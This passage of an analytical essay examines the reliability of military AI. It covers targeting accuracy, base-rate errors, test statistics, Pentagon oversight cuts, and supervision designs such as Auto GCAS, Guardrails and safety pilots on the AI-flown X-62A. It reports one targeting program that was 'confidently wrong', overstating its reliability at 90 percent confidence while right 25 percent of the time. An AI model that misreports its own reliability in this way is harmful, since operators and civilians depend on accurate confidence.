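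OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise at a US Army base in 2020. A program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank, soldiers agreed with its choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The tank had no crew to hide it, so it was an easier test than most enemy tanks would be.

The 60 percent figure is more than two years old and may be well below what Maven achieves today. More recent figures from officials measure speed and staffing. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image analysis, told The Cipher Brief that the time its models took to produce detections had improved by 80 percent in a year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported his claim that 20 people using Maven had matched or exceeded the performance of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the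 2003 Iraq war, but this comparison does not measure how many of the targets were correct. On accuracy, NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists models that "meet or exceed" human performance as an aim.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists recognising objects as one of the software's six basic capabilities, alongside others such as managing targets and planning operations. The 60 percent figure therefore does not measure the whole system's performance. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told NPR (2026) that she had heard claims that AI's errors could be controlled fairly well, but she thought those claims needed continual testing.

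### Snow, wrecks and misplaced confidence

Conditions matter so much because image classifiers learn from examples. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's algorithms had trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022 the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Unlike an analyst, who can usually identify a wrecked tank after seeing only intact ones, a classifier may need pictures of wrecks.

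A classifier may also report high confidence even when it is usually wrong. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program from 2021 that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90 percent. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, blamed the wrong training data and called the program "confidently wrong". A 90 percent score helps an operator only if about nine in ten identifications with that score are correct.

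### Camouflage and terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine the enemy is also trying to defeat the software. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds and deploys semi-autonomous drones at the front. He told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half the targets because they are all camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate, not the result of a controlled trial, but a company has little reason to understate what its technology can do. Matviyuk considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, where vehicles have to leave cover. He said an operator always commands the final strike, to protect civilians. The other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times also leave that decision to a person.

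Terminal guidance, in which the drone steers itself over the last part of its flight, is easier than searching because a person has already found the target and the software only has to track it. Camouflage that hides a tank from a classifier may not help once an operator has locked the drone onto the tank. The software can still lose the tank behind a house or in smoke, or start following another vehicle that crosses in front of it.

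Guidance software is fairly compared with a pilot under jamming, whose video may freeze just before impact. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and jamming breaks the link to 50 of them during the final approach. Its pilots hit with 40 of the 50 drones they can still control, and all the others miss. If guidance software took over whenever the link failed and hit with 30 of the 50 disconnected drones, the unit would get 70 hits instead of 40. The unit would be much better off with the software, even though the software would hit 60 percent of the time and pilots with a working link hit 80 percent.

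These numbers are invented, and the field evidence is much thinner. The Ukrainian drone that hit a Russian tank in November 2025 after losing its link shows that the method can work, but not how often. The drone that exploded beside the Zaporizhzhia gas station after failing to get round a building shows that the last stretch of the flight can also go wrong. To measure the benefit, a unit would have to launch drones with and without the software on the same days, against similar targets and similar jamming. It would also have to record what the misses hit, because a miss is far worse when the drone locks onto an ambulance than when it crashes in a field.

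### How a 98 percent accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

Searching a wide area raises the same difficulty as the city district with 10 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, because most objects in view are not targets. Suppose drones photograph 10,000 objects, 100 of them missile launchers. A detector finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else.

| | Launchers | Other objects | Total |
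|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the detector's 288 alerts, or 31 percent, are right. Yet it classifies 9,792 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy. A program that never raised an alert would be 99 percent accurate, because it would be right about the 9,900 objects that should not trigger one.

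In general, if launchers make up a share *p* of all the objects, and the detector finds a share *d* of the launchers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest:

share of alerts that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The answer depends heavily on *p*, which is a property of the area, not the detector. If the maker tests the same detector on pictures in which half the objects are launchers, 98 percent of its alerts will be right. A commander therefore needs to know *d* and *f* separately, and roughly how common launchers are where the drones will fly. Without those numbers, nobody can work out from Maven's 60 percent how many of its alerts were right.

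Whether 31 percent is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. At ten seconds per object, an analyst would need almost 28 hours to check all 10,000 objects. The 288 alerts take 48 minutes to check and include 90 launchers. Without the detector, the analyst could check 288 random objects in the same time and would see about three launchers. The detector is therefore extremely useful as a filter. But if its alerts triggered strikes without human review, 198 of the 288 strikes would hit something other than a launcher.

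It can be hard to say whether a person or a machine performs better. In the same example, suppose an analyst with the full 28 hours would find 80 launchers and wrongly flag 20 other objects. The detector misses fewer launchers but raises almost ten times as many false alarms. Staff deciding where to send a second reconnaissance drone should prefer the detector, since a wasted flight does little harm, but staff about to fire should prefer the analyst if they have 28 hours to wait.

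With less time, it can have the analyst check the detector's alerts. An analyst who confirms 90 percent of the real launchers and rejects 90 percent of the false alarms will pass on 81 launchers and about 20 false alarms, so 80 percent of the approved targets will be real launchers. That works only if the analyst and the detector tend to make different mistakes. A decoy that fools the software may also fool the analyst. For 90 percent of the detector's alerts to be right without an analyst, it would have to wrongly flag only about 10 of the 9,900 other objects, instead of 198.

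## Testing whether the system is reliable enough

The best planning tool in the DASH experiments produced viable plans 97 percent of the time. That is impressive when an officer checks each plan, but a weapon that attacked by itself with the same success rate would go wrong about once in every 33 attacks. Even a much higher success rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose a type of drone makes 1,000 attacks and ten go wrong. Its success rate is 99 percent whether those ten drones crashed in fields or hit ambulances. The overall rate is also the same if all ten errors happened among just 20 attacks made in fog, even though the failure rate in fog would then be 50 percent.

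Testers first have to decide what counts as a failure. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The directive lists coding errors, decoys, jamming and human error among the causes of failure, and a test without an enemy or a crew would miss many of them.

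### What each kind of test can show

Verification checks whether a system matches its specification, while validation checks whether a system built to that specification suits the job. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon on a realistic mission against people playing the enemy.

A drone may be required never to attack outside a certain square on the map. Engineers can verify this by examining the code and confirming that the drone turns back at the boundary. Validation may reveal that the drone gets its position from satellite signals, which an enemy can fake, so it could fly over a town while its software still places it inside the square. In an operational test, a tired sergeant may swap two digits and draw the square around the wrong valley. The code would match its specification in all three cases.

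Verification can sometimes prove that a claim holds for every possible input, for example that a drone always turns back when its calculated position crosses a set line. Nobody can write an equally exact specification of what a tank looks like, so testers have to estimate how often a classifier fails by trying it on a sample of cases.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an armed force wants fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 attacks. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one trial is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly accept a 5 percent risk of passing a weapon that is not good enough, so they choose *n* to satisfy

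(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The top of the fraction is about −3 and, when *p* is small, the bottom is about −*p*. So

*n* ≈ 3/*p*, or equally *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 failure-free trials. With only 300, testers can claim no more than a rate below 1 in 100.

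Many weapons that are reliable enough would fail this test. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the maximum allowed, has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure.

A single failure raises the number of trials considerably.

| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound if they occur in 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
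| 0 | 3,000 | 1.0 per 1,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 1.6 per 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 2.1 per 1,000 |
| 3 | 7,750 | 2.6 per 1,000 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they stop after 3,000 clean trials but add another 1,740 when they see one failure, a weapon whose failure rate is exactly at the limit will pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. And if engineers respond to the failure by changing the software, then strictly speaking the count returns to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

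*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that a failure also limits how confident an assessor can be about future runs. An assessor who gives some probability to the software having no faults can become almost certain, after enough failure-free runs, that the next hundred will be clean too. A single failure rules out faultless software. The assessor's confidence then levels off below certainty, however many clean runs follow, and it falls towards zero as the prediction covers more future runs.

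Some industries use far fewer trials. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. The formula above, adjusted for 90 percent confidence, requires 22. The shorter test must therefore rely on a further assumption about how the product fails. Engineers may have good grounds for such an assumption about a steel bearing, but they know much less about how image classifiers fail.

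### When live trials are scarce

If each trial destroyed a $100,000 munition, 3,000 trials would cost $300 million and, at ten a day, take most of a year. Makers of self-driving cars have a worse version of this problem, since demonstrating safety through road tests alone would take millions or billions of miles. They rely heavily on simulated scenarios instead. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with older methods of testing software.

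Scenario tests are a sensible way to look for faults because they concentrate on situations that seem dangerous. But the 3/*n* rule needs trials drawn at random from the operational profile, which is the range of situations a system will meet in use, each in proportion to how often it will occur. Testers can therefore cover every scenario on their list and still not know the remaining risk. They may also spend their time fixing faults that would rarely cause a failure. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing hundreds of these may improve safety less than removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

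A simulator can run a million attacks overnight, but if its programmers never modelled wet camouflage netting, none of those attacks will include it. A run without failures would then establish a very low failure rate only in the simulated world. Live trials are still necessary to check the simulator. Testers can use it to predict the results of 100 live attacks, including the failures, and see whether the predictions hold. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, has recommended that Pentagon test policy require testers to take part early, test in repeated rounds and use digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to a real system.

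Another way to get evidence is to put the weapon into use gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes an approach called confidence bootstrapping, in which early use is restricted enough to contain the risk, and each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat longer one. For instance, after 300 trials without a failure, a navy could allow 20 attacks in an empty area of sea. If the failure rate is at its upper bound of 1 percent, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one attack will go wrong, but a stray weapon would probably hit only water. However, even 3,000 attacks at sea without a failure would be weak evidence of how the weapon would perform in a harbour full of fishing boats.

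Limits on use reduce the range of conditions that testers have to cover. A force that allows a weapon to be used only by day, in one region and against one kind of radar can run all its trials under those conditions.

### How a clean record becomes misleading

The 3/*n* rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure as every future use and that one result has no effect on the next, but both assumptions tend to be false in war.

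A weapon may face conditions that were missing from its tests, as Maven's algorithms did with Ukrainian snow and tanks without turrets. Statisticians call this distribution shift. Suppose a weapon never fails in clear weather but fails in 1 of every 20 attacks in snow. If a tenth of its attacks take place in snow, its overall failure rate is 1 in 200, five times the limit of 1 in 1,000. Testers who ran all 3,000 trials in summer would see none of these failures.

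An enemy will look for such weaknesses. If one pattern of paint makes the software overlook a tank, a competent enemy will put that pattern on every tank, and a failure that occurred once in 1,000 random trials will occur almost every time. An enemy could also park decoys beside a hospital to draw an attack. Test teams should hire people to try to trick the software in similar ways, but if they find no successful trick in a month, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

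The obvious defence is to update the software quickly, but this makes the old evidence out of date. A team that releases a new version every two weeks and has time for 50 live trials of each can claim, at best, a failure rate below about 6 percent for the current version. Rerunning old scenarios will catch some new faults. Salako and Muhammad also point to statistical methods that carry evidence across an update, but these rely on assumptions, for example that the update improved the software. That assumption may be wrong, since retraining an image classifier on pictures of snow may make it worse at recognising tanks in sand.

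Identical weapons also tend to fail together. Suppose 100 drones attack at once and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the wrong target. If their errors are independent, at least one drone will make an error in roughly every tenth attack, and ten making errors together is practically impossible. If all 100 run the same software and encounter the same confusing scene, there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that every drone hits the wrong target. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but in the second they all happen in the same attack, which could be a massacre.

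This also affects how testers should count trials. If 30 flights of 100 drones produce 3,000 clean results, but the drones in each flight always succeed or fail together, the testers have only 30 independent trials. Their upper bound on the failure rate is nearly 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The 2023 directive covers most of these problems. However the Pentagon buys a weapon, testing must be realistic and include adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers must analyse unexpected behaviour and repeatedly probe the weapon's cyber defences. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. Such reprogramming makes sense against an adaptive enemy, but it is the kind of update that weakens earlier evidence. If the weapon changes after initial operational testing, further tests must show that critical safety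 features have not degraded. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require new tests.

The directive requires "sufficient confidence", suited to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It does not set a failure rate or a number of trials. This flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's gun and a drone that finds and attacks vehicles in a town should not have to meet the same numerical standard. But it makes the outcome depend heavily on the skill and independence of whoever judges the evidence.

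### Cuts to the test office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, does much of that judging and oversees the armed services' own tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to remove redundant functions and reduce its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

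Some of those programmes had finished testing, and others had merged or ended. More worryingly, in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route for buying weapons. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, often outside their expertise, and mentioned gaps in electronic warfare. Those gaps matter because the drones under test have to survive jamming. Military Times points out that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. The services still run their own tests, but they have an interest in good results for weapons they want.

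In July 2026 the office also restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine details in the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. An adaptive enemy would value a list of conditions in which a weapon fails, but outsiders also relied mainly on these reports and GAO's yearly assessment to check official claims. Two members of Congress, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), said publication helped ensure that critical deficiencies were fixed.

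### Gaps in the rules for buying software

The Pentagon buys much of its AI through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules for delivering software in frequent small releases. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) followed two imaginary programs through the pathway's planning phase. One combined camera, radar and signals data to recommend targets, and the other was a conventional flight planner. The rules worked reasonably well for the flight planner.

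For the targeting program, they found explicit guidance on testing, including how to set performance criteria for software whose behaviour varies. But most of it was in supplementary documents, and a program office that overlooked them could use tests designed for ordinary software. The guidance only partly covered how to detect a decline in performance and when to retrain. It also did not clearly require a record linking each release to its training data and model. Without such a record, engineers investigating a bad recommendation might be unable to tell whether someone had poisoned the data or attacked the code. They might also be unable to return to a version they knew was good.

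One person made all these judgments about the rules, and the study did not observe a real program. Lugo and Davis do not list Directive 3000.09 among their main documents. That directive does require monitoring, but it does not apply to software that only recommends targets.

A GAO survey of ten AI projects suggests that the monitoring gap occurs in practice. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use. That may be a good sign, since careful testers find risks. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, which is harder to excuse. The sample is small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

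### Delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of counter-drone equipment, which ranges from passive sensors to weapons. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals while others finish the paperwork. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. Hegseth told officials in a corrected version dated 5 November to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

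Two services that test the same jammer in the same conditions should pool their results, because 1,500 clean trials each give them 3,000 together. But pooling is unsafe if one service tested in a desert and the other will use the equipment beside an airport. The phrase "material change" also needs care with AI, because retraining can alter a system's behaviour while its hardware and purpose stay the same.

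The memo does not authorise compromises to public safety, according to a department statement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. But it changes the incentives, because an official with doubts about thin test data now has to defend a refusal in writing to a task force. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the task force's spokesman as saying it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy".

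### Learning in use

There are serious arguments for fielding a system early. Soldiers without a defence against drones die while testers work through 3,000 trials. If the enemy changes tactics every few weeks, a year of testing also measures performance against tactics that are no longer used. Combat exposes a weapon to the full range of real conditions, and engineers who get the results promptly can fix faults that no test range would have revealed.

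Hegseth summed up the policy in 2025 as increasing "acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Project Agincourt, which he began in September 2026 to speed the adoption of autonomous systems, applies the same idea. According to MeriTalk, its leaders wrote in October that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to cut.

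The objection to learning from a system's failures in use is that someone has to notice them. A drone that explodes after losing its radio link sends back no record of what it hit, and the people who know may be dead or behind enemy lines. When a supervisor cancels an attack, people may never find out whether the target was real. Salako and Muhammad found that logs which record failures but not their type (such as false alarm or missed danger) can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

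Early fielding also puts people at risk who had no say in the decision. Soldiers may gain from an unproven weapon while civilians bear most of the harm from its mistakes. Vinh Nguyen, a former intelligence official, writes in his part of *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a joint piece with Horowitz, that a standard "is only as good as the means to verify it". A force that shortens testing before release needs stronger monitoring afterwards, but the Pentagon has cut its test office and left it unclear whether some projects will be monitored. Early fielding is easiest to defend for equipment such as a jammer on a remote base, where mistakes seldom kill anyone and the crew can see them, and hardest to defend for drones that search a populated area without a communications link.

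### Setting an acceptable failure rate

Anthropic's claim that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons can be tested only against a stated failure rate in a stated setting. Someone who stresses capability would compare the harm from failures with the harm from going without. Suppose a counter-drone gun saves *b* lives a month, fires *N* times, and kills *h* people on average each time it picks the wrong target. It does more good than harm if

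*p* < *b* / (*N* × *h*)

If the gun fires 20 times a month, saves one life a month and kills three people per mistake, it must make fewer than one mistake per 60 firings to save more people than it kills. About 180 trials without a mistake would be enough to show that it meets this limit. Requiring 3,000 would lead to more deaths every month that the trials continued.

Someone who stresses control would reject the idea that saved soldiers cancel out dead civilians, and would distrust an estimate of *b* from people who want the gun. They might instead set a limit on wrongful attacks by the whole fleet. If 500 guns each fire 20 times a month for two years, they fire 240,000 times. To expect no more than one wrongful attack in that period, the rate must be at most 1 in 240,000, which would take 720,000 trials without a wrongful attack to show.

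No armed force could run that many live trials, so this standard leads to limits on how the system is used. Using only ten guns, in remote places, reduces the number of shots to 4,800 and the number of clean trials needed to 14,400. If a supervisor also approves every shot and catches nine in ten of the software's mistakes, the software itself can fail once in 480 shots, and 1,440 clean trials are enough. That calculation holds only if the supervisor still catches nine in ten mistakes after hundreds of correct recommendations in a row, which testers would also have to measure.

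## Designing supervision: lessons from military aviation

To catch nine in ten of a machine's mistakes, a supervisor has to notice each problem, understand it and act, often within seconds. Military aviation has decades of experience with this, and its records are unusually good because crashes leave wreckage and flight data and are investigated. In the F-16 fighter, the roles are reversed, and software supervises the pilot.

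### Automatic ground collision avoidance

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and brought the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

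The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force article by Shapiro, reports that the system first prompts the pilot to avoid the ground. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five g and then hands back control. On the ten-level scale of automation, this is roughly level 6, because the computer acts unless a person steps in.

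Auto GCAS leaves its recovery as late as it can. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees over flat ground at 400 knots, or about 206 metres per second. It loses about 146 metres of height every second. If an aircraft at speed *V* pulls *n* g out of a dive at angle *γ*, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, the height it loses before it is level is

height lost = (*V*²/*g*) × ln((*n* − cos *γ*) / (*n* − 1))

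At five g this comes to about 305 metres. Rolling upright takes another second, so the aircraft needs about 450 metres in total, plus a safety margin. If the system acted three seconds earlier, it would take over at almost 900 metres. It would then take control during every attack in which the pilot meant to dive to 600 metres, release a bomb and climb away.

Engineers call an unwanted automatic recovery a nuisance. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a nuisance-free recovery is "timely and aggressive", meaning that it starts late and pulls hard. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, explain that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have acted. Its designers ranked its requirements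 as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", in that order. They accepted that it might miss a few crashes, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

Pilots can also override Auto GCAS. The manufacturer's account, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, mentions an override function, and Hobbs and colleagues' requirements for such systems include letting the pilot interrupt a recovery, switch the system off and set the level of protection. A disoriented pilot who feels sure the aircraft is climbing could therefore cancel a recovery that was needed. The override adds little risk in cases like the one over Arizona, where the pilot was unconscious and could not have used it.

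### Lives saved and how pilots came to trust the system

According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that Auto GCAS, an automatic system for avoiding these crashes, can prevent 98 percent of those deaths. If both figures are right, it could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft between its introduction in late 2014 and 2023. Shapiro reports that in 2016 the Air Force expected it to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life.

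Other forces are now adopting Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, and Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Israel is buying it for its F-16s.

Pilots had good reason to be wary of software that could take control close to the ground. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which one pilot said that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single mistake. The developers kept its behaviour simple enough for any pilot to recognise. By 2010, according to Shapiro, they had made 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If those recoveries were typical of real ones, the failure rate was below about 1 in 560. Hobbs and Li also say that people think better of a system when they see it behave as its makers said it would. In September 2016,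 the Air Force released the cockpit video of the Arizona recovery, which let people see the system work.

Development took far longer than necessary. Shapiro writes that the system worked by the early 1990s but that the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. When he added them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because the pilot had reacted too slowly or was incapacitated. F-16 squadrons received the system 11 years later. Pilots whom it would have saved surely died in the meantime, which makes this a strong example of the dangers of delay. However, a count of crashes finally settled the matter, and there is no equally clear count of wrongly chosen targets.

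### Safety limits for human and AI pilots

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor watches a more complicated controller and steps in if the controller is about to break a safety limit. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but the controller in a run-time assurance system can be a neural network as well as a person. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to verify the monitor again whenever they change the controller. That eases the problem of frequent software updates, at least for failures that the monitor can detect.

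The monitor has to account for what the aircraft can still do as well as where it is. A jet 50 metres above the ground in a steep dive has not yet broken a rule against hitting the ground, but no manoeuvre can save it. The monitor therefore calculates whether a backup manoeuvre, started now, would keep the aircraft within its limits.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version of this on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. Auto GCAS switches abruptly from the pilot's commands to its own, whereas their software, called Guardrails, blends the two:

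command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command, where *λ* = e^(−*βh*)

*h* measures the remaining safety margin, and *β* sets how abruptly the software intervenes. Far from any limit, *λ* is almost zero and the pilot has full control. At the limit, *λ* is one and the backup manoeuvre, a level turn back the way the aircraft came, takes over completely. If *λ* is 0.5, the pilot asks for 3 g and the backup turn needs 2 g, then the aircraft pulls 2.5 g.

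In September 2024 a test pilot deliberately tried to break the limits set for the aircraft, in one test by trying to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive below a floor of 18,700 feet. Software guardrails kept the aircraft between the two and passed all 14 test points in the campaign, although in a separate test the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. Fourteen successes alone could not rule out a failure rate of almost one in five. The case for the software depends mainly on a mathematical proof, which uses a simplified model of the aircraft that leaves out the wind.

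### AlphaDogfight and the AI-flown X-62A

The X-62A is better known for dogfights, which grew out of the AlphaDogfight trials that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in August 2020. Eight teams entered AI pilots in a simulated contest between F-16s armed only with guns. The winner, a program from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none.

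The program had learned by trial and error over a huge number of simulated fights. It aimed extremely well and tended to attack head-on, a tactic that US pilots avoid in training because it risks a collision. It also received exact data on its opponent's position, while the human pilot had to look for the other aircraft through a virtual-reality headset. The result showed that software could outfly a skilled pilot in a narrow task with perfect information, but gave little idea of how well the software would perform with real sensors, several opponents or long-range missiles.

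DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then moved AI pilots from the simulator into the X-62A. They first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA did not say who won, but it reported that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour.

Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the AI off. They had to prevent a crash or a breach of the training rules, but did not have to judge whether the AI was fighting well. This was manageable because an experienced pilot can recognize a dangerous closing speed. According to DARPA, they never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

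That result was encouraging, though it came from only 21 flights, over which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots and simple limits made it reasonable to fly each new version without first completing thousands of failure-free trials. This would be much harder to arrange for a drone that can't carry a pilot, because its safety pilot would depend on a radio link.

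### Measuring trust in flight

DARPA also wanted to know whether pilots would let the AI fly while they attended to something else. It measured this in an L-29, a small jet trainer that the University of Iowa had fitted with sensors. The pilot under study sat in the back and managed a simulated battle on a screen. A safety pilot in front moved the controls as the AI directed, so that the AI appeared to be flying the aircraft.

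The sensors recorded the pilot's physical responses and gaze. A pilot who keeps glancing out of the window to check on the aircraft does not trust it much, whatever they say in a questionnaire afterwards. A pilot who concentrates on the battle seems to trust it more. These measurements are useful because they come from real flight, with g-forces and a risk of injury. But they measure trust only indirectly, since a hard turn may make the heart race and an overloaded pilot may stop looking out of the window.

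Hobbs and Li define trust partly as a willingness to be vulnerable, and they argue that it should match what the system can actually do, so more trust is not always better. Suppose two groups of pilots fly with software that handles 99 percent of situations correctly in clear air and 70 percent in cloud. One group looks up from their screens equally often in both conditions, while the other looks up far more often in cloud. The two groups might have the same average level of trust, but only the second is supervising sensibly. A good test would therefore include planned faults and record whether pilots catch them, as well as how relaxed the pilots are.

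According to Hobbs and Li, people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose confidence when it makes a mistake. A pilot who has seen only successful demonstrations may therefore trust the software too much on the first mission and too little after the first error. Training flights in which the software fails under controlled conditions would give pilots a more accurate picture of what it can do.

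### Collaborative combat aircraft

The US Air Force now intends to put these ideas into service. Its collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that accompany fighters and carry out tasks set by a pilot. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for two types, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance. It wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all, according to Executive Gov.

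In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight for the first time. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the pilot gave "high-level directives" and that the drone's software interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, notes that the Air Force did not disclose what these were. The flight showed that a pilot can direct a single drone this way. Outsiders cannot judge how much supervision the software needed without knowing how hard the tasks were or how often the pilot had to correct it.

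Broad orders save the pilot time but can be misunderstood. If a pilot tells a drone to patrol to the north and deal with any intruders, the software has to decide how far north to go and what counts as an intruder. In air traffic control, pilots repeat important instructions back to the controller so that misunderstandings can be corrected. A drone could similarly show its planned route and target on the pilot's display before acting. Checking the plan would take a few seconds, but the pilot would catch some misunderstandings before they did any harm.

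Display design matters too. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force* describes a 2025 test in which an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an older drone, the MQ-20. An executive at General Atomics, the drone's maker, admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard. For another test in February 2026, engineers put the autonomy software on the F-22 itself and replaced the tablet with a purpose-built interface.

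### Who authorises a shot

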